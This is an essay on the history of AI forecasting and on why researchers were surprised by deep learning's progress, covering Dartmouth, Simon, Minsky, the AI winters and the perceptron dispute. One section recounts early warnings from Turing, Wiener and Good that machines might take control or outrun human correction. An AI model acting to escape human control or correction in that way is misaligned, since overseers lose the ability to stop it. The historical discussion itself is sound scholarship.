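# Why AI researchers were surprised by their own progress, and whether they expected to succeed

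## What it means to expect AI research to succeed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that match human intelligence. The field took its name and this aim from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Machines now do a fair part of what the organisers hoped for, and many of the people who built them say the speed of progress surprised them. *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* (Ma, 2025) quotes Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, as saying that AI had "progressed even faster than I thought".

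It seems odd that AI researchers were surprised by their own progress, since people who spend a career trying to build something usually have some idea that it might work. They may never really have expected to succeed, or they may have expected success and misjudged only the date. The difference matters because the same people now make predictions about what comes next. But it is hard to choose between these explanations while "success" can mean anything from a slightly better translation program to a machine that can do every human job.

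### Terms and dates

Two approaches have competed for most of the field's history. One, symbolic AI, uses programs that reason with explicit rules and symbols that people write. A symbolic program for diagnosing illness might chain together several hundred rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", to reach a conclusion. The National Academies' profile *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) describes this approach as dominant in the 1970s and 1980s.

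A neural network has no such rules. It is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strength of each connection (its weight) from data. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains the training with handwritten digits. The network takes the brightness of every pixel and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights start out random. Each time the network receives a picture of a 2, the training procedure strengthens the connections that push towards "2" and weakens the ones that push elsewhere. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L measures how wrong the answer was and η is a small step size. ∂L/∂w is hard to find for a weight in the middle of the network, because that weight affects the answer through every later layer. Backpropagation, which Hinton and two colleagues popularised in 1986, finds it by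 starting at the last layer and working backwards with the chain rule from calculus.

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has been the dominant method in AI since the 2010s. Much of its progress has come from scaling, which is improving a model by using more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights) without changing the basic method. Understanding AI gives the example of AlexNet, a 2012 network with eight layers and 60 million parameters. A document reader that Yann LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, and AlexNet otherwise differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s.

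Researchers track such progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score and compare systems. An AI winter is a period in which funding and confidence in AI fell after researchers had promised more than they delivered. The main dates are these:

- 1956: the Dartmouth workshop.
- Mid-1970s: the first AI winter.
- Late 1980s to early 1990s: the second AI winter.
- 2012: AlexNet wins the ImageNet image recognition contest.
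- 2020: the company OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.

Progress has sped up since then, and scores on FrontierMath give an idea of the pace. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In the following months, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this up to 98%.

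The scores at the end of that rise come from a corrected set of problems, so they are not fully comparable with those at the start. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The correction cannot account for much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, far above the initial 5%. OpenAI had also funded the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI, had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the tier before the correction.

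The other figure comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5% (*ARC-AGI-3*). On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI advertises 99.9%, but that result depends on the custom adapter. The 62.7% comes from the standard testing software, which treats every company's model the same way.

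### Three things a researcher might expect

Suppose that in 2015 a researcher named Ana builds translation software with neural networks. She expects her next model to translate long sentences better than her current one, because she has found a fault in how the current one handles word order and thinks she can fix it. Her hunches of this kind are usually right. But she thinks the field probably won't reach human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) this century. HLMI means machines that can do every task, or nearly every task, as well as human workers. She also doubts that such machines would transform the world if they did arrive, because she thinks companies take decades to adopt anything and would probably take decades to adopt these machines too.

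Ana's views are consistent. She expects her research to succeed in her grant reviewers' sense of the word, but she does not expect AI research to succeed in the sense of 1956. A whole field could consist of people like Ana, who are confident about their next experiment but don't expect the field to achieve its founding aim. Other combinations are also possible. A philosopher who has never trained a network may feel certain that human-level machines would change everything, but have no opinion on whether anyone can build them.

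Real forecasters also hold these expectations separately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, went back over an article of March 2025 in which he had argued for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He had also written there that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. By October 2026 he thought he had been too slow on what the machines could do and right, so far, about the economy. (Whether the economy stays normal after machines reach human level is a further question, and his record does not bear on it yet.)

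A person can probably keep these expectations apart only up to a point before it becomes unreasonable. If Ana's fixes keep working for twenty years, together they are evidence about the larger goal, even if she never considers them together. AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, found a similar puzzle when the dates researchers gave for human-level AI did not follow from their own estimates of past progress. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* lists several possible reasons. Researchers may have grounds to expect acceleration that their estimates of the past leave out. They may expect progress in a few fast-growing subfields to be enough. Or the question of when human-level AI will arrive may be so hard that the answers are meaningless. The first two reasons would make the dates earlier than past progress suggests, so a researcher who keeps small and large expectations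 apart is not necessarily pessimistic about the large one.

### Kinds of surprise

The simplest kind of surprise is about timing, when researchers correctly expect AI to do something but misjudge when. In a 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to write Python code for standard algorithms such as quicksort (a common method for sorting lists) around 2026. AI did it in 2021, five years earlier, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. Robots and game-playing, however, advanced more slowly than the same survey had predicted.

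Being surprised by which method worked doesn't necessarily shorten someone's timeline (their estimate of when a stated capability will arrive). A reader with more than 30 years in areas related to symbolic AI commented on the Understanding AI article that he had never thought neural networks capable of anything beyond character recognition. The approach he had backed lost, yet he still doubted that AI would reach human level this decade.

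Expecting AI research to succeed also involves expectations about the consequences. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) paraphrases Hinton as telling an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He now says that nobody knows how to keep such systems under control, and that they are closer than he ever believed. Only the method has given him no cause for surprise, since he worked on neural networks through decades when most of his colleagues thought them a dead end. A researcher can be right about which method will work and still misjudge how soon it will matter and what it will bring.

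This distinction affects how much we can infer from a researcher's admission of surprise. A researcher who expected AI to write quicksort in 2026 misjudged the speed of progress, but one who never considered what a superhuman machine would do may have held only an assumption that nobody had pressed them to examine, rather than a mistaken belief.

### Practical bias

One possible reason AI researchers were surprised by the timing of their progress is that they judged what a research method could become by how it performed in their own daily work. "Practical bias" is a working label for this habit, not an established technical term.

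Ana's job shows how this might work. Say she tests her program on 1,000 difficult legal sentences and it translates 20 of them correctly. She spends the day on the 980 failures, because that is where she will find the next fault to fix. A year later the program gets 40 right, twice as many, but there are still 960 failures, far more than she can read, and her working day feels much the same. She concludes, reasonably given what she sees, that neural networks are nowhere near translating legal prose.

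If the doubling continues, however, the count goes from 40 to 80, 160, 320 and 640, and the program handles most of the sentences five years after her first test. Todd admits to a mistake of this sort in his own early forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that, with steady progress on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who counts failures will hardly notice the early steps. (The doubling has to slow down as the score approaches 100%, so the arithmetic holds only at the low end.)

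Ana's inference isn't foolish. She doesn't know whether the doubling will continue, and many methods that work badly never improve. A researcher's daily work is evidence, and sometimes the best available. Relying on it becomes a bias when she gives it too much weight, for instance by treating the faults of this year's program as limits of the method, when a larger program of the same design might not have them. The same habit can produce overconfidence, as when a researcher whose program does well on small problems in her laboratory concludes that it will soon do well on large ones.

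Practical bias is therefore hard to establish from an underestimate alone. Ana might have given a late date because she distrusted neural networks on theoretical grounds, or because her colleagues would have laughed at an early one. There would be better evidence of the bias if people who handle a method's failures every day expected less of it than equally informed people who only watch its scores.

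### How past beliefs can be recovered

Looking for such a pattern requires knowing what researchers believed before the results came in, and the evidence for that is uneven. Documents from the time are useful because later events cannot alter them. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past predictions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, partly because he kept meeting the argument that a history of hype is a reason to distrust new forecasts. But authors write for an audience, so a proposal to a funder probably sounds more confident than its author feels, and a cautious journal article less confident. Most people in Ana's position never write about human-level AI, and their silence could mean disbelief, prudence or lack of interest.

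Surveys can reach researchers who never published their expectations. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and checked whether participants differed from non-participants. A survey can show how opinion is spread across a field, which no collection of documents can, but it shows less well how firmly people hold their opinions. Ana may have worked out her date for HLMI in the half-minute after reading the question. Surveys also word HLMI in different ways, which changes the answers.

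Scored forecasts are the most exact, since each one attaches a number and a deadline to a claim that somebody later checks. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecaster predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the same group guessed 20 percentage points too low. Either result alone would give the wrong idea of the group's accuracy. Single misses also prove little, because an event given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared an earlier survey's predictions with events and found that six milestones had come sooner than the experts expected and six later, which is about what unbiased guessing would produce. Their main drawback is limited coverage. Planned Obsolescence observes that machine learning researchers rarely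 register predictions, and those who do are volunteers answering questions that somebody found easy to score.

The remaining evidence is recollection, which is plentiful but the least reliable. It can cover things that no survey did, such as what a researcher took for granted or avoided thinking about. But people tend to remember their old beliefs as closer to the outcome than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias leads people to understate their surprise, which counts in favour of a researcher's report of having been surprised. Researchers may also have reasons to exaggerate their surprise, since it makes a warning more vivid and helps to excuse them for not having given the warning sooner.

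## What researchers wrote before the results, 1950 to 2013

### The Dartmouth proposal

The four organisers of the Dartmouth workshop wrote down what they expected in August 1955, the year before it took place. They were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets; Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer; and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund ten men for two months, so the organisers had a reason to sound hopeful.

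The proposal promised fairly little, despite its reputation for overconfidence. It started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves, and they expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these over the summer. They gave no date for a machine as intelligent as a person, and wrote nothing about how such a machine would affect the world or whether it might be dangerous.

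The 1955 Dartmouth proposal was probably most wrong about hardware. It said that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, or about 9 kilobytes. AlexNet's 60 million parameters, at 32 bits each, would fill the memory of about 26,000 such machines. Still, nobody in 1955 had a program that would have become intelligent with more memory, so it was reasonable to blame programming.

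Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013) tried in *AI prediction case study 1* to judge the proposal by what people knew at the time. They found it careful on the whole, lacking only a few caveats that some parts might be hard. The organisers had spent years turning complicated problems into simple models and the models into working machines. Computers already did calculations that only very able people could do, and nobody had yet noticed that the things people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, are often the hardest to program. Armstrong and colleagues still called the predictions very wrong, because nobody had completed any of the tasks by the time they wrote. Since then, at least the language tasks have been completed, more than half a century after the summer project was proposed.

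If this account of the organisers' reasons is right, practical bias made them too optimistic. They had solved the problems they worked on, and the remaining problems looked similar. But an outsider who knew the same facts might well have agreed with them, so it is hard to call their confidence a bias.

### What Simon and Minsky predicted

Herbert Simon gave dates. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, printed a talk that Simon had given on behalf of both men at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957. Long extracts appear in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

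- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

The chess prediction came true after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon also said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he didn't say how many years that would take.

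Herbert Simon acknowledged to his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter O from A. Another designed small electric motors, another played a decent game of checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina. The program he knew best, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems, so it isn't surprising that he expected a program to prove an important new theorem soon.

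He may have had a theoretical reason too. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. Someone who believed this would have seen good chess as evidence about other intelligent behaviour. This theory of intelligence would be mistaken, and a researcher could have held it without ever writing a program.

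Simon's most famous prediction came in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser looked up the original and found it less dramatic in context. Simon was making an argument about comparative advantage, the principle that it is most efficient to give each worker the job where their advantage is largest or their disadvantage smallest. Suppose a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as well as a person and drives a digger twice as well. If machines are scarce, the machine should keep the accounts and the person should drive the digger. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough terrain, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving and face-to-face service. He thought they would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that did it.

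Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have had HLMI in mind. Simon may instead have meant HLMI but expected its consequences to be mild. In that case, he would have held the opposite view from Ana on capability, since he thought the machines were coming soon, but a similar view on how little they would change.

Minsky was bolder about capability. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1967 he wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Neither prediction had come true when he died in 2016, though he had allowed decades for both.

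Darrach (1970), in a *Life* article about a robot at Stanford, quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", and one with incalculable powers a few months after it reached genius level. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and there are good reasons to believe him. Muehlhauser points out that the article misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes the robot as ready to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. One of the Stanford researchers complained that Darrach had written about seeing the robot roam the halls, though nobody had demonstrated anything for him.

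### How typical the optimists were

To test whether AI had been hyped repeatedly, Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of the field, found the original sources of many published predictions, and asked himself what he would have believed at the time. He places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973.

He found far fewer predictions of human-level AI in the second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, than its reputation suggests. That wave was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One such system, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. People overestimated how widely such programs would sell, but few promised human-level machines. The argument that forecasts of human-level AI have repeatedly failed is therefore based mostly on one episode.

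Even that episode involved fewer people than the quotations suggest. The vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon their authors expected AI to reach human level, and opinions varied widely in the only expert survey of the period, Donald Michie's 1972 poll. The collection of 65 dated forecasts that Muehlhauser examined is a poor guide to what a typical researcher thought. Only five come from the earliest AI scientists, while 18 come from a close group of futurists in the 1990s and 23 from a single interviewer's work in 2011 and 2012. Together, these make up about 70% of the collection. The people who assembled it also had ties to the futurists, and might have found different forecasts if they had moved among machine learning researchers.

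The usual story leaves out researchers like Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal but said in 1961 that computers had had only "qualified success" in simulating thought. He suspected that efficient pattern recognition and translation would need a new type of computer, in which groups of components did a job together and no single component had a simple function, which is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he wrote that work on imitating nerve cells was important, but that he did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two because the simulations had a few thousand cells at best and the brain had billions. In the same article he warned that people who predict technology are usually too cautious, because they extend a straight line when the real growth is exponential.

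Minsky and McCarthy argued the optimistic side at the 1961 panel where Shannon spoke. John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, had described the limits of the programs he knew. McCarthy answered that Pierce's picture was static, drawn from "computers as they are today" and from practices that were in some cases already obsolete. He was accusing Pierce of something very like practical bias. Minsky added that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. (By one estimate that Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.) Pierce asked how long they would have to wait, and whether he would live to see it.

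McCarthy was right that it is a mistake to judge a method by its current state, but the man he accused of doing so was much closer to the truth about the next few decades. Judging a method this way gives good forecasts for as long as the method doesn't improve, and in 1961 nobody could show that it would.

Muehlhauser guesses he might have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He was particularly impressed by a 1965 report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that criticised the AI methods of the day, and that AI researchers hardly answered. He admits he can't know how any of it would have read to someone who had not seen the next fifty years.

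### Turing, Wiener and Samuel on control

These predictions concern when machines would match people. Fewer researchers wrote about what would happen next, but they started early. In about 1951, Turing gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. He argued against the common claim that nobody can make a machine think for them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, quotes the talk's conclusion in *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022). Turing said that once the method of machine thinking got going, machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers." Without giving a date, he added, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

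Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, made a fuller argument in *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that a machine can produce things nobody has put into it, and that people cannot always step in and correct it. This contradicted the popular belief that people can always correct a machine because it can only produce what they put into it. Wiener's main evidence was IBM's checkers program.

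Such a program chooses a move by scoring the position it leads to. In the simplest case the score is V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ, where each f measures a feature such as pieces gained or mobility and each w is that feature's weight. A program with fixed weights plays rigidly, and an opponent can learn to trick it. A learning program periodically reviews past games and works out which weights would have best fitted the games that were won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this the program could beat the person who had programmed it. He took this as proof that a machine can exceed some of its designer's limits.

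He then conceded that people may be able to understand anything a machine does, but argued that they may need far longer to understand it than the machine takes to do it. A driver who notices a wall too late will hit it even though his brakes work. Similarly, an operator could have the power to stop a machine but not realize in time that he should.

In the last part of his argument, Wiener compared machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants wishes literally. If a factory's program maximises the output of bottles, the owner may go bankrupt from unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

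Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a reply in *Science* later that year and called it a refutation. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. He thought a program could rewrite its own rules, and one machine could design another, but only because somebody had told it how to proceed, and that this could never produce a machine with a will of its own, however elaborate it became.

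Samuel was answering a stronger claim than Wiener needed. The enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" doesn't want anything, and it floods the house by following its instructions. Wiener's argument works just as well if every intention in the machine comes from a person, as long as that person can get the instructions wrong and find out too late. Samuel could fairly say that the programmer is then at fault, but the machine is no safer for that. His reply does count against the idea of machines rebelling, which Wiener had invited by writing about slaves who dominate their masters.

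Neither man changed his view much. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said there was "definitely" a danger of machines getting the upper hand unless people took a realistic attitude. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised another Wiener paper as level-headed, in contrast to the 1960 article. He also feared that recent computers would have greatly increased what he called Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

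Samuel's objection was a philosophical one about will, and he did not argue that his program played too poorly to worry about. So there is only weak evidence that working on the program every day biased him against seeing danger in it.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so if a machine could do all intellectual work better than any person, it could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could then design an even better one. In 1959 Good wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur at this point, after which machines would solve the problems of science and nobody would need to work.

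Whether the process explodes depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time in years is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, so the machine can complete any number of redesigns within two years. If each takes twice as long instead, ten redesigns take 1,023 years.

Good expected little warning before highly intelligent machines arrived. In 1962 he argued that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby might then cost many times as much, but giving it the potential of the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. He guessed that the whole project would be finished in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

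His predicted dates moved later as the work went on. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which means between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he was predicting 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 guess.

Good's best-known sentence is from 1965. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out that condition. So he had seen the problem of control, and he hoped the machine would help to solve it.

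### Whether the pioneers looked past human level

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, claimed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the pioneers of AI believed human-level machines were near but mostly did not consider what lay beyond them, or that the work might be risky. Turing, Wiener and Good did consider such questions, but none of them quite belongs to the group he meant. Turing died in 1954, before the field had a name, and Wiener and Good were mathematicians who commented on AI more than they built it.

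Wiener is also only a partial counterexample to the claim, because he saw the risk without expecting human-level AI soon. His warning does not depend on machines being cleverer than people overall, and he thought there would be some level at which the brain stayed ahead for a long time. When his friends told him that a machine would play master chess in 10 to 25 years, he declined to make his own forecast. Simon, going by what he published, expected a great deal from machines but did not see much risk.

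The Dartmouth proposal said that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself. Minsky, who co-wrote it, said in public that machines might surpass people. In 1963 Shannon, another co-writer, took up the question of what to do "if the machines get smarter than we are and start to take over", which he described as a problem that people often discussed. He answered that the problem was a long way off, if it ever arose.

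So Bostrom's claim about what the pioneers considered is too strong. At least two of the four Dartmouth authors wrote or spoke about machines more intelligent than people. They could hardly have missed Wiener's warning either, since Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper cutting headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". Bostrom's claim about risk is stronger. Shannon gave risk a few sentences and could set it aside because he thought the machines were far away, but anyone who shared Minsky's timeline had less excuse for doing so.

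### What the winters did to public statements

By the mid-1970s, optimistic predictions like Simon's had become risky for researchers who needed funding. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that it saw no prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill led the British government to stop supporting AI research at all but two universities. Funding for neural networks had also nearly disappeared after a dispute over perceptrons, an early, simple kind of network.

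Muehlhauser knows of only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated hardware trends to predict when computers would match it. Three predictions is a tiny sample, but it fits the idea that people who looked at their programs had stopped giving dates, while a few who looked at hardware trends continued.

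Researchers could still discuss the long run if they avoided specific forecasts. McCarthy told an interviewer in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that success would take between five and 500 years.

When funding returned in the 1980s, the older researchers were nervous. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, AI researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The early researchers may therefore have expected less than their proposals promised, and so had less reason to be disappointed later.

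The best-known warning came in 1984, near the top of a boom, at a panel of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The moderator, Drew McDermott, described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. To prevent an "AI winter", a phrase that comes from AI researchers, he asked his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public.

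The winter came anyway. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes what such periods do to research proposals. Applicants avoid the term "AI" and write "machine intelligence", "automated cognition" or "decision support" instead. In the late 1980s and early 1990s funders tended to favour specific applications, such as image understanding and planning, over general approaches to intelligence. Even the previous decade's fashionable term faded. The first AAAI conference, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in the title, but for some years after 1989 expert systems no longer appeared in titles there. (Part of the reason is that deployed applications had moved to a conference of their own.)

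Muehlhauser's sources agree that researchers had discovered how hard the problem was, and he thinks this is mainly why they retreated from bold forecasts. He is probably right about many of them, but the proposals that avoided the word "AI" show that people also changed their language to suit funders.

### The question returns

Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) with the question "What if we do succeed?" Researchers rarely raised the question in print at the time, and it was slow to reach the main conferences. The AAAI held a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009, and Russell brought the question to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2013.

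Russell's slides for that session, *The Future of AI*, began by asking why anyone was doing AI. He answered that researchers wanted to create intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better, and that "we believe we can succeed". He then quoted Good's line about the last invention, without its condition about control, and added that success would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. He asked the panel what the best and worst plausible cases were, whether anyone could affect the outcome and what they should do now. The panellists included a former president of the AAAI and Sebastian Thrun, a developer of Google's driverless car.

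A year after AlexNet won its contest, Russell remarked in his slides that progress was accelerating, but he gave no date for success. Nine years later he still found that the AI literature seldom considered what success would bring. He had pressed that question harder than any other researcher, but not because he thought neural networks were about to succeed. He did not think that general-purpose AI was close, and he expected the field to turn back from pure deep learning towards logic and probability in the coming decade.

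## Who expected neural networks to work

### The perceptron dispute

Russell's doubt that deep learning would be enough was common. Researchers had largely given up on neural networks twice before 2012. The first time, they gave up on the perceptron, which the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the late 1950s. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs the dispute over the perceptron from documents and interviews with people on both sides.

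In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for Rosenblatt's work, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM 704 and showed it squares on the left or the right of a field, and it identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron had learned to tell left from right but could not tell a square from a triangle of about the same size, because it treated two pictures as similar if they covered the same part of its field of view. Rosenblatt later compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though he had told reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

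Marvin Minsky had gone to school with Rosenblatt and had tried neural networks before he moved to symbolic AI. He told Olazaran that by 1965 the machines "didn't seem to be going anywhere", while their builders were asking for money for bigger ones. So he and Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, tried to work out what such machines could and couldn't do. They published the results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

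The simplest case involves two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, where θ is a threshold. Suppose we want it to fire when exactly one input is on. It must fire for each input alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. It must not fire when neither is on, so θ can't be negative. Adding the two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, which is at least θ. The perceptron therefore also fires when both inputs are on, so no choice of weights works.

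One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem if it fires only when both inputs are on and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. If the other weights are 1, the output unit receives 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are, so with a threshold of 0.5 it fires only in the first case. Researchers on Rosenblatt's side knew this years before 1969, but they lacked a good way to make a network with such hidden units learn its own weights.

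Minsky and Papert proved more general limits on perceptrons that first pass a picture through fixed detectors, each of which covers only a few points. To tell whether the number of dark points is odd or even, at least one detector has to cover the whole picture. To tell whether the dark points form one connected shape, the detectors have to cover more and more points as the picture grows. An ordinary computer program does both tasks easily. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people can't do them at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an even number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception.

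Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to networks with several layers would be "sterile". They added that finding out whether they were right was an important research problem.

### From a theorem to a verdict

Many AI researchers nevertheless treated the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Olazaran argues that the mathematics did not require this conclusion, and that Minsky and Papert's side won because it had more money, stronger institutions and better access to computers. By 1969 hardly anyone was left to answer them. Bernard Widrow thought the theorems were irrelevant to the more complicated networks he had been building, but he had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to robots after its funding ran out in 1966.

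Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron, which he called Tobermory after a cat in a short story by Saki. He wanted it to see a mouse, hear it squeak and say aloud that it was a mouse. But he couldn't raise the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff, who helped to fund AI research at ONR, recalled that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give millions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reports that ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, much of which went to Minsky. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Five years later, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence that intelligence works by manipulating symbols. Such hypotheses were absent partly because funders had stopped paying for the main competitor.

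Olazaran is right that the theorems did not settle the matter, but his interviews also contain good reasons for giving up on neural networks. Widrow and the Stanford group left the field before *Perceptrons* came out, and nobody had a satisfactory way to train hidden units. Even Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) repeats the popular story that *Perceptrons* caused most people to abandon neural networks. This probably gives the book too much credit, though Minsky was happy to claim it in 1981. Papert, more ironically, retold the story as a fairy tale in an essay on the Daily Papert site, with himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

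Minsky complained that the machines were going nowhere, which sounds like practical bias, since he was judging the potential of bigger networks by the small ones that existed. Rosenblatt and Block saw the same failures more closely, yet expected more of the method. Block was encouraged that the simple perceptron could learn at all, though he admitted that no existing perceptron could begin to compete with a mouse.

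### Grounds for hope, and better-behaved rivals

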